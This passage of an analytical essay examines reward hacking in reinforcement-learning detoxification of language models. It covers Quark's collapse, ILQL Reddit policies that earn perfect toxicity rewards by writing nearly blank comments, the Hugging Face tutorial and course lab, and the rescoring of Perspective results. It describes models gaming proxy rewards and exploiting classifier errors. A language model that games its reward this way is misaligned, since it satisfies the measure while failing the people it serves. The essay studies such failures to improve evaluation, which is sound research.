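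*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), a later theoretical study, is less optimistic about mixing in real data, which it describes as a partial remedy that does not fully restore diversity. It proposes alternating between conflicting rewards instead. Full Quark uses neither remedy exactly, since its other four groups consist mostly of its own lower-ranked texts, but these also let it learn from more than the top-ranked texts.

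The theory can't fully explain the ablation, however. A perfect learner would base its predictions for the best token only on the best group, even if it also trained on the others, so full Quark should collapse as well. The difference must come from imperfect learning, which supports the overfitting explanation. But the version without reward tokens also trained only on the best group, and it lost much less variety and reduced toxicity much less. Lu and colleagues do not explain why removing the token made such a difference. A learned token that precedes every prompt may help training shift all the outputs at once, but the experiment does not test this.

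Removing the KL term from full Quark changed little, whereas Faal and colleagues got broken, looping text when they removed it from their PPO-based method. This is probably because Quark is also restrained by learning to imitate texts in a pool, all of which came from GPT-2 or from a policy only a few rounds removed from it. PPO has no fixed set of texts to imitate and can keep increasing the probability of anything that earns an above-average reward. Quark's KL term also had a small weight, and it was apparently still in place when the policy trained only on the best group and collapsed.

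Stronger optimization also reduced fluency in full Quark. Lu and colleagues report that a larger β lowered perplexity but slightly increased toxicity. Using more than five groups, which makes the best group more selective, lowered toxicity but made the language slightly worse.

Quark does not inherently favour monotonous text. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues rewarded variety when training a smaller GPT-2 that tended to repeat itself on Wikipedia text. The share of repeated three-word sequences fell from 65% to 31%, and human fluency ratings rose from 1.89 to 2.75 out of 5. The policy trained on its best texts lost variety because the toxicity score did not reward variety.

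### Why human raters saw much smaller differences

Quark's toxicity probability, as measured by Perspective, was about a tenth of DAPT's, but human raters saw no difference between the two. For each test set, Lu and colleagues used 100 prompts and took two continuations per prompt from each model. Three raters judged which text in each pair was less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and could favour neither.

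Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the metric covers 25 continuations per prompt, while a rater sees only one from each model. If each model's continuations are independent and equally likely to be toxic, the toxicity probabilities imply that about 2.9% of GPT-2's continuations are toxic, 1.8% of DAPT's, 0.18% of PPO's and 0.14% of Quark's.

These values predict how often exactly one text in a pair would be toxic by Perspective's standard. The table compares those predictions with the raters' choices on RealToxicityPrompts.

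| Quark compared with | Only the other text toxic (predicted) | Only Quark's text toxic (predicted) | Raters found Quark less toxic | Raters found Quark more toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.9% | 0.1% | 21% | 7% |
| DAPT | 1.8% | 0.1% | 12% | 12% |
| PPO | 0.2% | 0.1% | 12% | 12% |

In at least 97% of pairs, then, either both texts or neither would be toxic, and a rater using the same standard would call a tie. The tenfold difference between DAPT and Quark therefore becomes a predicted lead of only 1.6 percentage points, which the study was too small to detect. With 200 comparisons per pair of models, the standard error of the lead is about 3.5 points, and a lead of 1.6 points would need roughly 3,600 comparisons to reach two standard errors. The sample may have been even smaller, because the reported total of 1,200 comparisons covers only 100 prompts across the six pairs of models.

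Perspective scored PPO and Quark almost the same, but the raters still preferred one text in 24% of comparisons, split evenly between the two. Some of these choices were probably guesses or reactions to mild differences in tone, far below Perspective's threshold of 0.5. The 12% of comparisons in which raters found Quark more toxic than DAPT are therefore weak evidence that Perspective missed abuse in Quark's writing.

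Raters gave Quark a lead of 14 points over GPT-2, about five times the predicted 2.8. They may have noticed milder rudeness that the threshold ignores. The prediction also assumes that every prompt has the same probability of producing a toxic continuation, so it is too low if some prompts provoke abuse much more often than others. For example, if that probability were 0.5% for half the prompts and 9.7% for the rest, GPT-2's toxicity probability would still be 0.52, but 5.1% of its continuations would be toxic.

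If raters were equally sensitive to the difference between Quark and DAPT, Quark's lead there should have been about 8 points instead of zero. Chance could explain the shortfall, since it is at most about two standard errors. Alternatively, Quark's policy may have learned to lower its Perspective scores in ways that people don't notice, so that part of its advantage over DAPT was not real. The results on story prompts suggest otherwise, since raters found Quark less toxic than DAPT in 16% of those comparisons and more toxic in 10%. To settle the question, raters would need to judge many more texts, or a held-out classifier would have to score them. Lu and colleagues released the trained models, so such a test is possible.

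### Later training on the same score

Later studies continued to use Perspective as both reward and measure. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-2 Large with PPO and compared two kinds of reward. The first was a single reward for the whole text, equal to one minus its toxicity score. The second was given after each sentence and equaled the drop in the score since the previous sentence. If the score is 0.05 after one sentence, 0.60 after two and 0.55 after three, the second sentence earns −0.55 and the third earns 0.05. Over a whole text, the sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, but they also identify which sentences raised the toxicity score.

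Sentence-level rewards worked better than a single reward. The average highest toxicity score fell from 0.192 for GPT-2 to 0.130 with a single reward and 0.081 with sentence-level rewards. Perplexity rose from 9.58 to 11.75 with a single reward, but only to 9.77 with sentence-level rewards, and variety hardly changed. Wu and colleagues say that the toxicity scores came from the "PERPLEXITY API", evidently a misprint for Perspective. They took the highest score among only four continuations, so 0.081 isn't comparable with Quark's 0.196, which is based on 25. They averaged the results over three training runs but did not ask people to judge the detoxified text.

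In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) added a second signal to PPO. Perspective scored each finished text, and GPT-3.5 marked the words that made it toxic. The toxicity probability fell to 0.007, half that of the collapsed version of Quark, but perplexity was only 11.72 and the share of distinct word pairs was still 0.80. Training can therefore reach a very low toxicity probability without the loss of variety that occurred when Quark trained only on its best texts.

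Cao and colleagues also trained a policy using only GPT-3.5's feedback, and it scored better on Perspective than a policy trained on Perspective's own reward. If GPT-3.5 judged the texts without access to Perspective's scores, the result shows that a policy can earn low scores from Perspective without learning to exploit its errors. But the method allows GPT-3.5's input to include the reward, so its feedback may not have been fully independent of Perspective's.

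## Reddit comments that were never toxic because almost nothing was said (2022)

When Lu and colleagues trained Quark only on its least toxic texts, the policy lost much of its variety but still produced writing. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, trained GPT-2 to write Reddit comments and brought its average toxicity penalty to 0.00. At the settings that achieved this, the model produced very few different comments. One version produced practically the same comment every time, and that comment was probably blank.

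### Learning from comments that people had already written

PPO and Quark send the policy's own texts to the classifier throughout training. Snell and colleagues instead used offline reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a fixed collection of texts and their rewards. Their collection held 4 million Reddit comments, and their model was the smallest GPT-2. Each comment received a reward of 0, −5 or −10 based on OpenAI's toxicity filter.

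According to an OpenAI reply in the forum thread *How does the content filter work?*, the filter classifies text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and OpenAI built it to err on the side of caution. The three rewards evidently correspond to the three labels.

The filter apparently classified each comment without its context. *Content-Filter JS code*, a user's translation of OpenAI's documented code, submits only the message and gets back one label. If so, the filter, like Perspective, could miss abuse that depends on the post above the comment.

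GPT-2 with ordinary fine-tuning, which ignores the rewards, averaged −3.51. This means the filter penalized 35% of its comments if it classed all of those as unsafe, or 70% if it classed them all as sensitive. Human raters called its comments toxic in 43 of 159 ratings, or 27%, so the filter seems to have been stricter than the raters.

The reward has only three levels, so the model gains nothing by making a comment look safer once it counts as safe. A policy trained on Perspective scores, by contrast, can nearly always increase its reward slightly. The model with the three-level reward still has an incentive to overdo safety because it chooses each word using an estimate of the finished comment's penalty, and that estimate is rarely zero before the comment ends.

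### How a value function changes the choice of words

Snell and colleagues called their method implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). It adds two estimates to the language model. Q(text, word) is the reward to expect after adding a particular word to the text so far, and V(text) is the reward to expect before choosing the word. Leaving out some details, training on a recorded comment works as follows:

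1. For every word except the last, Q moves towards the V of the text that now includes that word.
2. At the end of the comment, Q moves towards the reward that the comment earned.
3. V moves towards the Q values of the words that people used at that point, but it gives more weight to the good ones.

The third step minimizes the average of w × (Q − V)², where the weight w is τ if Q is above V and 1 − τ if it is below. Suppose half the recorded continuations of a text lead to a reward of 0 and half to −10. V is then −5, the plain average, when τ = 0.5, and rises to −1 when τ = 0.9. A high τ makes V an estimate of how well a comment can turn out if the writer chooses carefully among words people actually used.

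The comparison method, single-step RL, uses the plain average. Its estimates assume that the rest of the comment will be as abusive as Reddit comments usually are.

When the model writes, the program combines these estimates with the probabilities from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the comments:

new probability ∝ P(word under fine-tuned GPT-2) × exp(β × (Q − V))

V is the same for every candidate word, so only differences in Q affect the choice. As with GeDi, the adjustment happens during generation, and a user can change β without retraining.

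The formula resembles the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, applied word by word, except that here a larger β means stronger optimization. A β of 32 corresponds roughly to a penalty weight of 1/32. Because these rewards span ten points, the equivalent weight for a reward between 0 and 1 would be about 0.003, compared with the 0.1 at which Faal and colleagues started.

### Why stopping is the safest next word

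At every step, the model can output a symbol that ends the comment. If the comment is harmless so far, ending it guarantees a reward of 0, and adding another word can only keep the expected reward at 0 or lower it.

Suppose fine-tuned GPT-2 has a 5% probability of ending the comment at this point, and continuing carries a 1% risk of an unsafe comment, for an expected reward of −0.1. The odds of stopping then grow by a factor of exp(0.1 × β), which raises the probability of stopping to 7% at β = 4, 21% at β = 16, and 56% at β = 32. If the same numbers hold at each word, 77% of fine-tuned GPT-2's comments continue for at least five more words, compared with fewer than 2% at β = 32.

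Single-step RL should be more prone to this, because it scores each word by the reward expected if ordinary Reddit writing follows. Suppose even the safest opening word leads to an expected reward of −1. At β = 32, the odds of ending the comment immediately rather than choosing that word are then multiplied by e^32, or about 80 trillion. Even if fine-tuned GPT-2 almost never writes a blank comment, a factor that large can make up for a very low starting probability.

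ILQL has two safeguards against overrating strange words. It learns V only from words in the recorded comments, and a conservative term lowers the estimated value of words that people did not use at that point. These safeguards offer little protection against brevity, because people do post plenty of short, harmless comments, and the estimate that such comments earn 0 is correct.

### A perfect score and about seven different comments

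The paper's main results include the perfect average of 0.00. An appendix gives each policy's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are:

H = −Σ p(x) × ln p(x)

The sum runs over all possible comments x, and p(x) is the probability that the policy writes x. If the policy chooses evenly among N comments, the entropy H is ln N. In general, e^H is the effective number of different comments, which is the number of equally likely comments that would give the same entropy.

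| Model | Average reward | Entropy in nats | Effective number of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −3.51 | 137.7 | about 6 × 10^59 |
| Single-step RL, β = 16 | 0.00 | 4.38 | about 80 |
| ILQL, β = 32 | 0.00 | 2.00 | about 7 |
| Single-step RL, β = 32 | 0.00 | 0.03 | about 1 |

These figures must cover whole comments, because GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, which limits the entropy of a single token to about 10.8 nats. If a typical token in a Reddit comment contributes about 3.5 nats (a perplexity of 33), an entire comment from ILQL at β = 32 has less entropy than one typical token.

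The effective number can differ from the number of distinct comments a policy writes. A policy that writes one comment 80% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over 1,800 others also has an entropy of about 2.00 nats. The entropy of 0.03 nats for single-step RL at β = 32 is much less ambiguous, because the most likely output always has a probability of at least e^−H. One output therefore accounts for at least 97% of what that policy writes.

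A policy can have low entropy and still be good. A model that always gave the same excellent reply to a given post would have zero entropy for that post. Many of the earlier experiments also had GPT-2 choose the most probable word every time, which removes all randomness without making the text empty. Calling the low entropy a collapse therefore requires evidence about what the comments contained.

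### Evidence that one version wrote nothing

Snell and colleagues report that single-step RL at β = 32 scored 0.0 on both ROUGE and BERTScore, which compare a generated text with a reference text. ROUGE counts the words and phrases the two texts share. BERTScore compares their words by meaning, using the internal representations of a neural network. In *BERTScore*, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the metric on the outputs of 363 translation and image captioning systems.

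Unlike translations of a sentence, which should resemble each other, two good replies to a Reddit post may have nothing in common, so a low score on either measure would be unremarkable. A score of exactly zero is surprising, because BERTScore is usually above zero for any two English texts.

Blank text may or may not get a BERTScore of zero, depending on the software and on which of three numbers a researcher reports. Precision measures how well each word of the generated text matches something in the reference, recall measures the reverse, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). According to the release notes in *bert-score 0.3.13*, version 0.3.10 corrected an error that gave blank texts a recall above zero. Repro's documentation page *Zhang et al. (2020)* says that Repro, another program that runs BERTScore, returns 0 for all three numbers if the text is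 empty, and that the original code returned a non-zero recall.

The fault therefore seems to have affected only recall. When precision is 0, F1 is 0 regardless of recall, so if the score Snell and colleagues reported was F1, blank comments would have produced it with either version.

The ROUGE and BERTScore results of zero, together with an entropy of 0.03 nats, make it likely that the policy almost always ended the comment before writing anything. But a comment consisting only of a full stop would also get a ROUGE score of zero, and a fixed, irrelevant phrase could have had a BERTScore of 0.0 if the researchers used the optional rescaling that puts unrelated sentences near zero. In any of these cases, the policy had stopped replying to people.

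The evidence on ILQL at β = 32 is less specific, because its entropy of 2.00 nats could come from either a policy that is silent most of the time or one that rotates among a few stock replies such as "Thanks".

### What the human raters could and could not detect

Human raters agreed with the filter. They called comments from ILQL at β = 32 toxic in 0 of 164 ratings and comments from single-step RL toxic in 0 of 159. If the ratings were independent, the true rates would probably be below 2%, compared with 27% for ordinary fine-tuning.

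The 159 ratings were not independent in any useful sense. The policy produced the same output at least 97% of the time, so most of the ratings were of the same comment. The result is still correct, but it gives hardly any information about how the model would handle a provocation, because the model no longer responds to one.

Toxicity ratings could not have exposed the problem, because an empty comment deserves a perfect rating. Snell and colleagues also asked raters about diversity, and the raters found the comments at β = 4 more diverse than those at β = 32 in 282 of 289 comparisons (98%).

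The usual automatic checks also handle blank comments poorly. Perplexity is an average over the words of a text, and a blank text has no words. A program that skips blank texts would calculate the average from the few remaining comments and might report a normal value. The share of distinct word pairs has the same weakness.

Entropy drops as soon as a policy goes silent. It also falls when a policy gets stuck in a loop, whereas the perplexity of looping text can improve. But high entropy doesn't show that the text is good, since a model that writes random words also has very high entropy. Researchers also need the policy's probabilities to calculate entropy, and they may not have these for a model available only through an online service.

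### A correct classifier and an incomplete reward

No mistake by the filter explains this outcome, since neither a blank comment nor "Thanks" is toxic. Better labels might have repaired some of the damage that Xu and colleagues found, but here even a flawless classifier or a held-out one would have given these comments the same reward.

The comments failed in ways the reward didn't cover. People want a comment to respond to the post, have some content, and differ from the last one, but the filter measured none of this and the training added no reward for it. The formula still includes the probabilities from fine-tuned GPT-2, which did write like a Reddit user, but at β = 32 a difference of 0.5 in the expected reward outweighs a factor of nearly 9 million in those probabilities.

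The main problem is that a blank comment earns as much as the best comment anyone could write. The model can only lose points, but shifting the scale would not fix this. If 10 were added to every reward, so that comments earned 10, 5 or 0, finished comments would rank in the same order and a blank one would still earn the maximum.

Training offline did not prevent the problem either. It protects against a faulty classifier, since a policy that never submits its own texts during training can't probe the classifier for errors. But the reward was also incomplete, and the easiest way to earn it was already in the data.

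This is reward hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition, as long as the true reward includes having a conversation. It also meets the stricter requirement that the proxy be sensible and the result be worse than the original model. The proxy was sensible because fewer toxic comments would improve Reddit, and a commenter who never comments is arguably worse than one who is toxic a quarter of the time.

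Amodei and colleagues' distinction between reward hacking and side effects is harder to apply here. The reward did not account for conversation, just as the reward in their example did not account for the vase. But breaking the vase did not help the robot, whereas the Reddit model got a better score by saying less. In that respect it is closer to the cleaning robot that closes its eyes, although that robot wrongly detects no mess, while the filter was correct that the Reddit comments were not toxic.

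### The trade-off at β = 4

Snell and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off between diversity and optimization that the user can tune through β. Their results at intermediate settings, such as β = 4, support this. At that setting, the average reward was −0.47 and the entropy 151 nats, so the model gained 3.04 of the 3.51 points available over ordinary fine-tuning (87%) with no loss of entropy. Between 5% and 9% of its comments still drew a penalty, depending on how many of those were unsafe rather than merely sensitive.

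The increase in entropy from 137.7 to 151 nats rules out the kind of collapse seen at β = 32. It could come from longer comments rather than more varied writing, since entropy adds up over a comment and, at 3.5 nats per token, about four extra tokens would account for it. The increase also doesn't show that the comments were good.

Gaining the last 0.47 points of reward eliminated almost all of the variety. The perfect score shows that the optimization method worked, since it was supposed to maximize whatever reward it received. But few people would choose β = 32 for any purpose, so it is not a reasonable extreme of a trade-off for producing a less toxic commenter, even though someone who saw only the average rewards would pick it over β = 4.

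A small change to the reward might have reversed that ranking. If a relevant comment earned a bonus of 0.5, a twentieth of the penalty for an unsafe one, a model that wrote relevant comments with an average penalty of 0.47 would score slightly higher than a silent one. Relevance is difficult to measure, though, because the program that awards the bonus would be another proxy. A bonus for length would be easy to calculate, but a policy could earn it by repeating a harmless phrase.

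## The Hugging Face detoxification tutorial and the course exercise (2023)

Hugging Face's public tutorial *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* shows programmers how to detoxify language models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters with TRL, the company's library for reinforcement learning. The Reddit experiment had only three levels of reward, but in the tutorial, harmless text earns more reward the safer it looks. In 2023 the education company DeepLearning.AI gave its students a smaller version of the exercise and a lecture on reward hacking.

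### A reward that keeps rising for harmless text

The developers used only those prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that scored above 0.3 for toxicity, because a model that rarely writes abuse gives the training little to correct. For the reward, they chose a hate-speech classifier from Facebook, a version of RoBERTa, which is a close relative of BERT. It gives every text two numbers called logits, a for "neutral" and b for "hate", and a standard formula turns them into a probability:

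P(neutral) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The developers tried this probability and the logarithm of the toxicity score as rewards, but training went most smoothly with the neutral logit alone.

The logit can keep rising after the probability levels off near 1. *Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning* (Fernando, 2023) gives the same classifier's logits for two sentences about a film. The last column shows the probability if the neutral logit were 1 higher.

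| Sentence | Neutral logit | Hate logit | P(neutral) | P(neutral) with the neutral logit 1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone didn't like the film | 3.11 | −2.49 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| The film was "terrible, dumb and stupid" | −0.69 | 0.37 | 0.256 | 0.484 |

If the reward is the logit, both changes raise it by one point. If the reward is the probability, the change to the rude sentence raises it by 0.23 and the change to the polite one by only 0.002. Any real network has a highest logit it can produce, but until the policy reaches it, making harmless text look even more harmless is rewarded as much as removing abuse.

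The logit probably worked better in training because the probability would have varied too little between continuations for the policy to learn much from it. Before any detoxification, the four small models that Hugging Face tested had average toxicity scores between 0.008 and 0.020 on part of RealToxicityPrompts, so almost every continuation would have earned a non-toxic probability close to 1. The logit gives these continuations more widely spread rewards, but the policy then learns mainly from differences between harmless texts.

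Some of those differences are probably the classifier's mistakes. Suppose it gives a harmless text about Muslims a neutral probability of 0.99 and a similar text about gardeners 0.999. If the two logits for each text roughly mirror each other, as in Fernando's examples, the neutral logits differ by about 1.2. With a KL penalty of β = 0.2, the optimal policy would multiply the probability of the gardener text relative to the other by about 300. If the reward were the probability instead of the logit, the factor would be only 1.05.

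The classifier gave the sentence insulting the film a 74% probability of being hate. This is a false positive, because "hate" in this classifier means abuse aimed at characteristics such as religion or gender, according to Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity*. The tutorial acknowledges that toxicity classifiers are biased and that detoxification can reduce variety. It recommends comparing the models' fairness and diversity before using them.

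Hugging Face also warns that the largest models were hard to train and collapsed easily if the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was too high. Oversized updates can ruin a model's writing without raising its reward, so such a collapse isn't evidence of reward hacking.

### The test probably used a Danish classifier

To test the finished models, the developers prompted them with toxic comments, had them write 30 more tokens, and scored the results with Hugging Face's toxicity measure. By default, that measure loads the same RoBERTa classifier that was used in training. If the developers kept the default, the test could not have detected a model that exploited the classifier, because a text wrongly scored as non-toxic during training would get the same score in the test.

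The developers apparently didn't use the default classifier. *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models* (younesbelkada, 2023) is a test script with the same dataset, sample size and text length as the tutorial, but it loads a different classifier, "da-electra-hatespeech-detection". alexandrainst's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection* describes what seems to be the same classifier, or a close relative, as a detector of offensive Danish, whereas the tutorial's language models write English.

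The script's measure was also set up for the Danish classifier. It is a copy of Hugging Face's measure that looks for the label "offensive", which the Danish classifier has and RoBERTa lacks, so simply substituting RoBERTa would stop the script with an error.

If this script produced the published results, they avoid the problem of using one classifier as both reward and test, but they are hard to interpret. Hugging Face's documentation shows both classifiers' scores for the same two English sentences. RoBERTa gave "she went to the library" 0.0002 and "he is a douchebag" 0.8564. The Danish classifier gave them nearly equal scores, 0.0176 and 0.0203. It may detect some English swear words, since Danes use them too, but a lower score from it is weak evidence that an English text has become less abusive.

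### What 400 samples per model can show

The tutorial reports the mean and standard deviation of the scores for 400 texts from each model. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after training, and all the texts are independent, the standard error of the difference between the means is

√((s₁² + s₂²) / 400)

| Model | Mean before | Mean after | Reduction | Standard error | Reduction in standard errors |
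|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.1627 | 0.1148 | 0.0479 | 0.0195 | 2.5 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.1884 | 0.0916 | 0.0968 | 0.0191 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.1699 | 0.1510 | 0.0189 | 0.0206 | 0.9 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain GPT-Neo 2.7B's result, but it could easily explain GPT-J's. GPT-J's 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of 0.02 to a reduction of 0.06, so the training could have slightly increased toxicity or cut it by as much as about a third. Hugging Face describes the gap for this model as less clear. The developers had frozen some of its layers to fit such a large model onto one graphics card, and they suggest that training more of them might help.

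The texts are not fully independent, because the script gives every model the same comments in the same order. If a provocative comment tends to raise the scores both before and after training, the true standard error of the reduction is smaller than a calculation assuming independence gives. For GPT-J, the paired scores would need a correlation of about 0.8 for the reduction to reach two standard errors, which is unlikely because each continuation is sampled at random.

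The calculation also doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Hugging Face kept only its best models, which would exaggerate the improvements if the developers chose them by their test scores. The results cover only toxicity, so they can't show whether lowering GPT-Neo 2.7B's toxicity score also made its writing duller or less fluent.

### The lecture's model that gushes praise

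DeepLearning.AI made its course with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and the outline of *Generative AI with Large Language Models* (2025) still includes a video on reward hacking. According to *Week 3 Part 1*, a learner's detailed notes, the lecturer gives the example of detoxifying a model that completes "This product is" with "complete garbage". Training first makes the completions more polite, but the model then drifts too far from the original and starts adding phrases it has learned will bring very low toxicity scores. *Generative AI with LLMs Week 3 (1)* (Huang, 2023) lists two of these phrases, "the most awesome, most incredible thing ever" and "Beautiful love and world peace all around."

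The lecturer presents these phrases as a hypothetical example, not as the output of a trained model, and also warns that a model could start writing ungrammatical nonsense if that maximized the reward.

It would be surprising if a reward for avoiding toxicity produced gushing praise, because a neutral sentence like "This product is made of steel" isn't toxic either. A reward for positive sentiment would explain the praise better, and the lecture blurs the two by describing the reward model as one that performs sentiment analysis. The documented failures of detoxified models are changes of subject, lost variety, loops and outputs with almost no text. The closest match to the lecture's example is a sample from Faal and colleagues' run without a KL penalty, which is the remedy the lecture proposes. That sample started with "a positive influence" and then began to loop.

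### What happened when learners ran the exercise

In the course's third lab, students use PPO to detoxify FLAN-T5, a Google model that summarizes everyday conversations. In Fernando's notebook, training changes only 1.4% of the model's 251 million parameters and runs for ten steps of 16 conversations each, using 160 of the 8,017 available.

The lab uses RoBERTa's neutral logit as the reward and RoBERTa's hate probability as the test, so a falling score could mean either that the model became more polite or that it learned to produce text RoBERTa misclassifies. If the score rises, training has failed even by the classifier it was optimizing for.

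The program also scores each summary together with the conversation it summarizes. A quarrel in the conversation therefore lowers the reward even if the summary is polite, and training the model cannot change the conversation.

In Fernando's run, average toxicity rose 46%, from 0.030 to 0.043, but the test covered only 11 conversations and the increase is about 0.6 standard errors. Many learners reported similar results on the course's forum. In the thread *Reinforcement learning made my lab model MORE toxic*, Chris reported an increase of 64% and another learner reported 56%. A staff member replied that some people had got much better results by rerunning the lab. The thread *Lab 3* reports an increase of 56% and worse summaries.

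Toxicity fell in some other runs. It dropped from 0.042 to 0.018 in *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification*, and the learners in *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification* had both increases and decreases. The learner who started *Feedback on Lab 3* got a 20% improvement, restarted the lab, and then saw toxicity rise from 0.025 to 0.042. That learner also tried a toxic prompt and thought the second model repeated the prompt's offensive words more often than the original did.

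These reports are anecdotes, and people are more likely to post when something has gone wrong, so the share of bad runs on the forum is a poor measure of how often runs went badly. The scores before training are more informative. They ranged from 0.018 to 0.042, although everyone started with the same model and, if they ran the lab unchanged, tested it on the same 11 conversations. The lowest score before training was about as good as the best score after it. Random variation in the summaries can explain nearly all the reported changes. Learners guessed that the model had too little training and that the conversations weren't toxic to begin with, which would explain why there was no larger effect.

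Some learners noticed odd summaries and suspected reward hacking. In *Lab 3 Qualitative Evaluation of PPO model; wonky results*, one learner blamed the KL penalty for failing to prevent it, and a reply agreed that it "sure looks like reward hacking". But Fernando's notebook suggests a simpler explanation. The summaries there were already odd before training: in one, of a conversation about hats, the original model wrote that someone "might consider a pig for Amanda". The lab samples each word from the model's whole vocabulary, including very improbable words, which alone can produce such sentences.

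The reward also did not rise consistently. Fernando compared summaries of 20 conversations before and after training, and the reward went up for eight and down for twelve. The KL divergence was 29 at the first step and 24 at the last, so there was no sign that the policy was drifting away from the original model.

The learner who wrote *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?* argued that a 10% reduction in toxicity had no real-world effect beyond "learning to play Meta's toxicity classifier". The lab does reward this, but a 10% change on so few conversations is too small to show that the model had learned even that. The learner's example was the summary whose reward had risen most, by about 0.6. In the conversation, Alice cancels a visit to Mrs. Brown because her mother is ill. The original summary said that Alice was bringing money and couldn't see her mother. The new one correctly described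 the cancelled visit and the reason for it, but wrongly added that Alice didn't want to go.

The lab's layout encourages this kind of suspicion because it sorts the summaries by how much their reward rose. Learners see the largest increases first, and random variation produces some large increases even when the average hasn't changed.

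## Rescoring old results with newer and different classifiers

Unlike the course exercise, studies that relied on Perspective for their final scores depended on a classifier that kept changing. Jigsaw retrained the service without letting users choose a version, so the same text could get a different score a year later. In early 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues at the research lab Cohere for AI rescored texts from earlier studies with Perspective to see how much the results had changed.

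### How far the scores had moved

RealToxicityPrompts had 21,744 toxic prompts when Gehman and colleagues published it in 2020. It had 11,676 by Perspective's February 2023 scores, a drop of 46% (the text of the rescoring paper gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed from non-toxic to toxic.

Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The toxicity score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Most of the largest increases were for prompts with misspelled or compound swear words, which the older version had missed. Some of the false alarms that Welbl and colleagues found in 2021, such as the description of a Belgian-style ale, might have disappeared too.

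Mixing old and new scores makes a model look safer than it should. Researchers often score a model's continuations themselves but keep the published division of the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. By the newer standard, nearly half of the "toxic" prompts are non-toxic, and models probably respond to them with less abuse. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well as the continuations, the models' toxicity on toxic prompts went back up.

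They also rescored the outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had such similar scores that a small change moved them several places, so the number of changed ranks makes the effect look larger than it was.

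The detoxification results changed more. UDDIA, the method introduced in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation*, was only a few months old, but rescoring the same continuations lowered its expected maximum toxicity from the published 33.2% to 23.6%. Within the range from the least to the most toxic method in the comparison, UDDIA still moved closer to the most toxic, while DAPT, the version of GPT-2 with further training on nontoxic text, moved closer to the least toxic.

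UDDIA probably moved because its paper compared new scores with ones copied from Liu and colleagues' 2021 study. If Perspective was already giving lower toxicity scores by then, the copied scores were too high, and UDDIA looked better than it was. This can't explain DAPT's move, because DAPT and the other older methods got their first scores in the same study. The newer version of Perspective must have lowered DAPT's scores more than theirs.

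The results for Quark may have the same problem. Lu and colleagues reprinted the 2021 scores for GPT-2 and DAPT next to their own 2022 scores for Quark. Part of Quark's tenfold lead over DAPT may therefore come from a more lenient Perspective, which would help explain why human raters saw no difference between the two. The leniency is unlikely to explain all of Quark's improvement over GPT-2. If GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity of 0.527 fell by 29%, as UDDIA's did, it would be 0.37, still almost twice Quark's 0.196.

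### Telling a changed classifier from an exploited one

None of these changes shows that a language model exploited Perspective. Rescoring changed the classifier but not the texts, and even the prompts, which people wrote, scored lower. To detect exploitation, researchers would need to take outputs from an untreated model and an optimized one, and score both sets with the old and the new classifier. The numbers below are invented.

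| Outputs | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Optimized model, if only the classifier changed | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Optimized model, if it had exploited the old classifier | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Under the old classifier, the optimized model's score is 0.2 times the untreated model's. That ratio stays the same if the new version lowers every score by 30%, but it rises to 0.57 in this example if the model had learned to exploit errors that the new version corrects. Comparing ratios is safer than comparing differences, because a score of 0.10 has less room to fall than a score of 0.50.

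A higher ratio would not prove that the model had learned a particular trick. Optimization favours texts that the old classifier happened to underrate, and a second classifier will tend to score those somewhat higher anyway. The two versions may also share errors, so people would have to rate a sample of the texts. Their ratings would also show whether the model meets the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*.

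Pozzobon and colleagues had most of the data for this test, but none of the models in their comparison of detoxification methods was trained by reinforcement learning on Perspective's scores. DAPT comes closest, because Liu and colleagues used Perspective to choose its training documents. If DAPT had benefited from the old version's errors, it should have looked worse after rescoring, but it looked better.

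*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is not about toxicity, applies a similar design to language models that grade answers. One model supplies the reward during training. A panel of three stronger models then grades the same answers by the same criteria, so any gap between the two grades must come from the graders. The panel's verdict on each criterion must be unanimous, which could produce a gap even before training starts. Growth in the gap during training is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the size of the gap.

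### Training on one classifier and testing with another

Few detoxification studies publish the training classifier's score next to one from a separate classifier. Texts that DeepMind selected with a BERT classifier also scored well on Perspective, but choosing among four texts is weak optimization.

*Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) has the most useful numbers for reinforcement learning. Li, Wei and colleagues trained a classifier on 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million nontoxic comments from a Kaggle competition, and used Perspective only for testing. Their method, TOLE, rewards each token according to how much it raises the classifier's probability that the text is nontoxic. They also ran PPO and Quark, presumably with the same reward, so their results can be compared with those of Lu and colleagues, who had trained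 on Perspective.

| Model | Source of the reward | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
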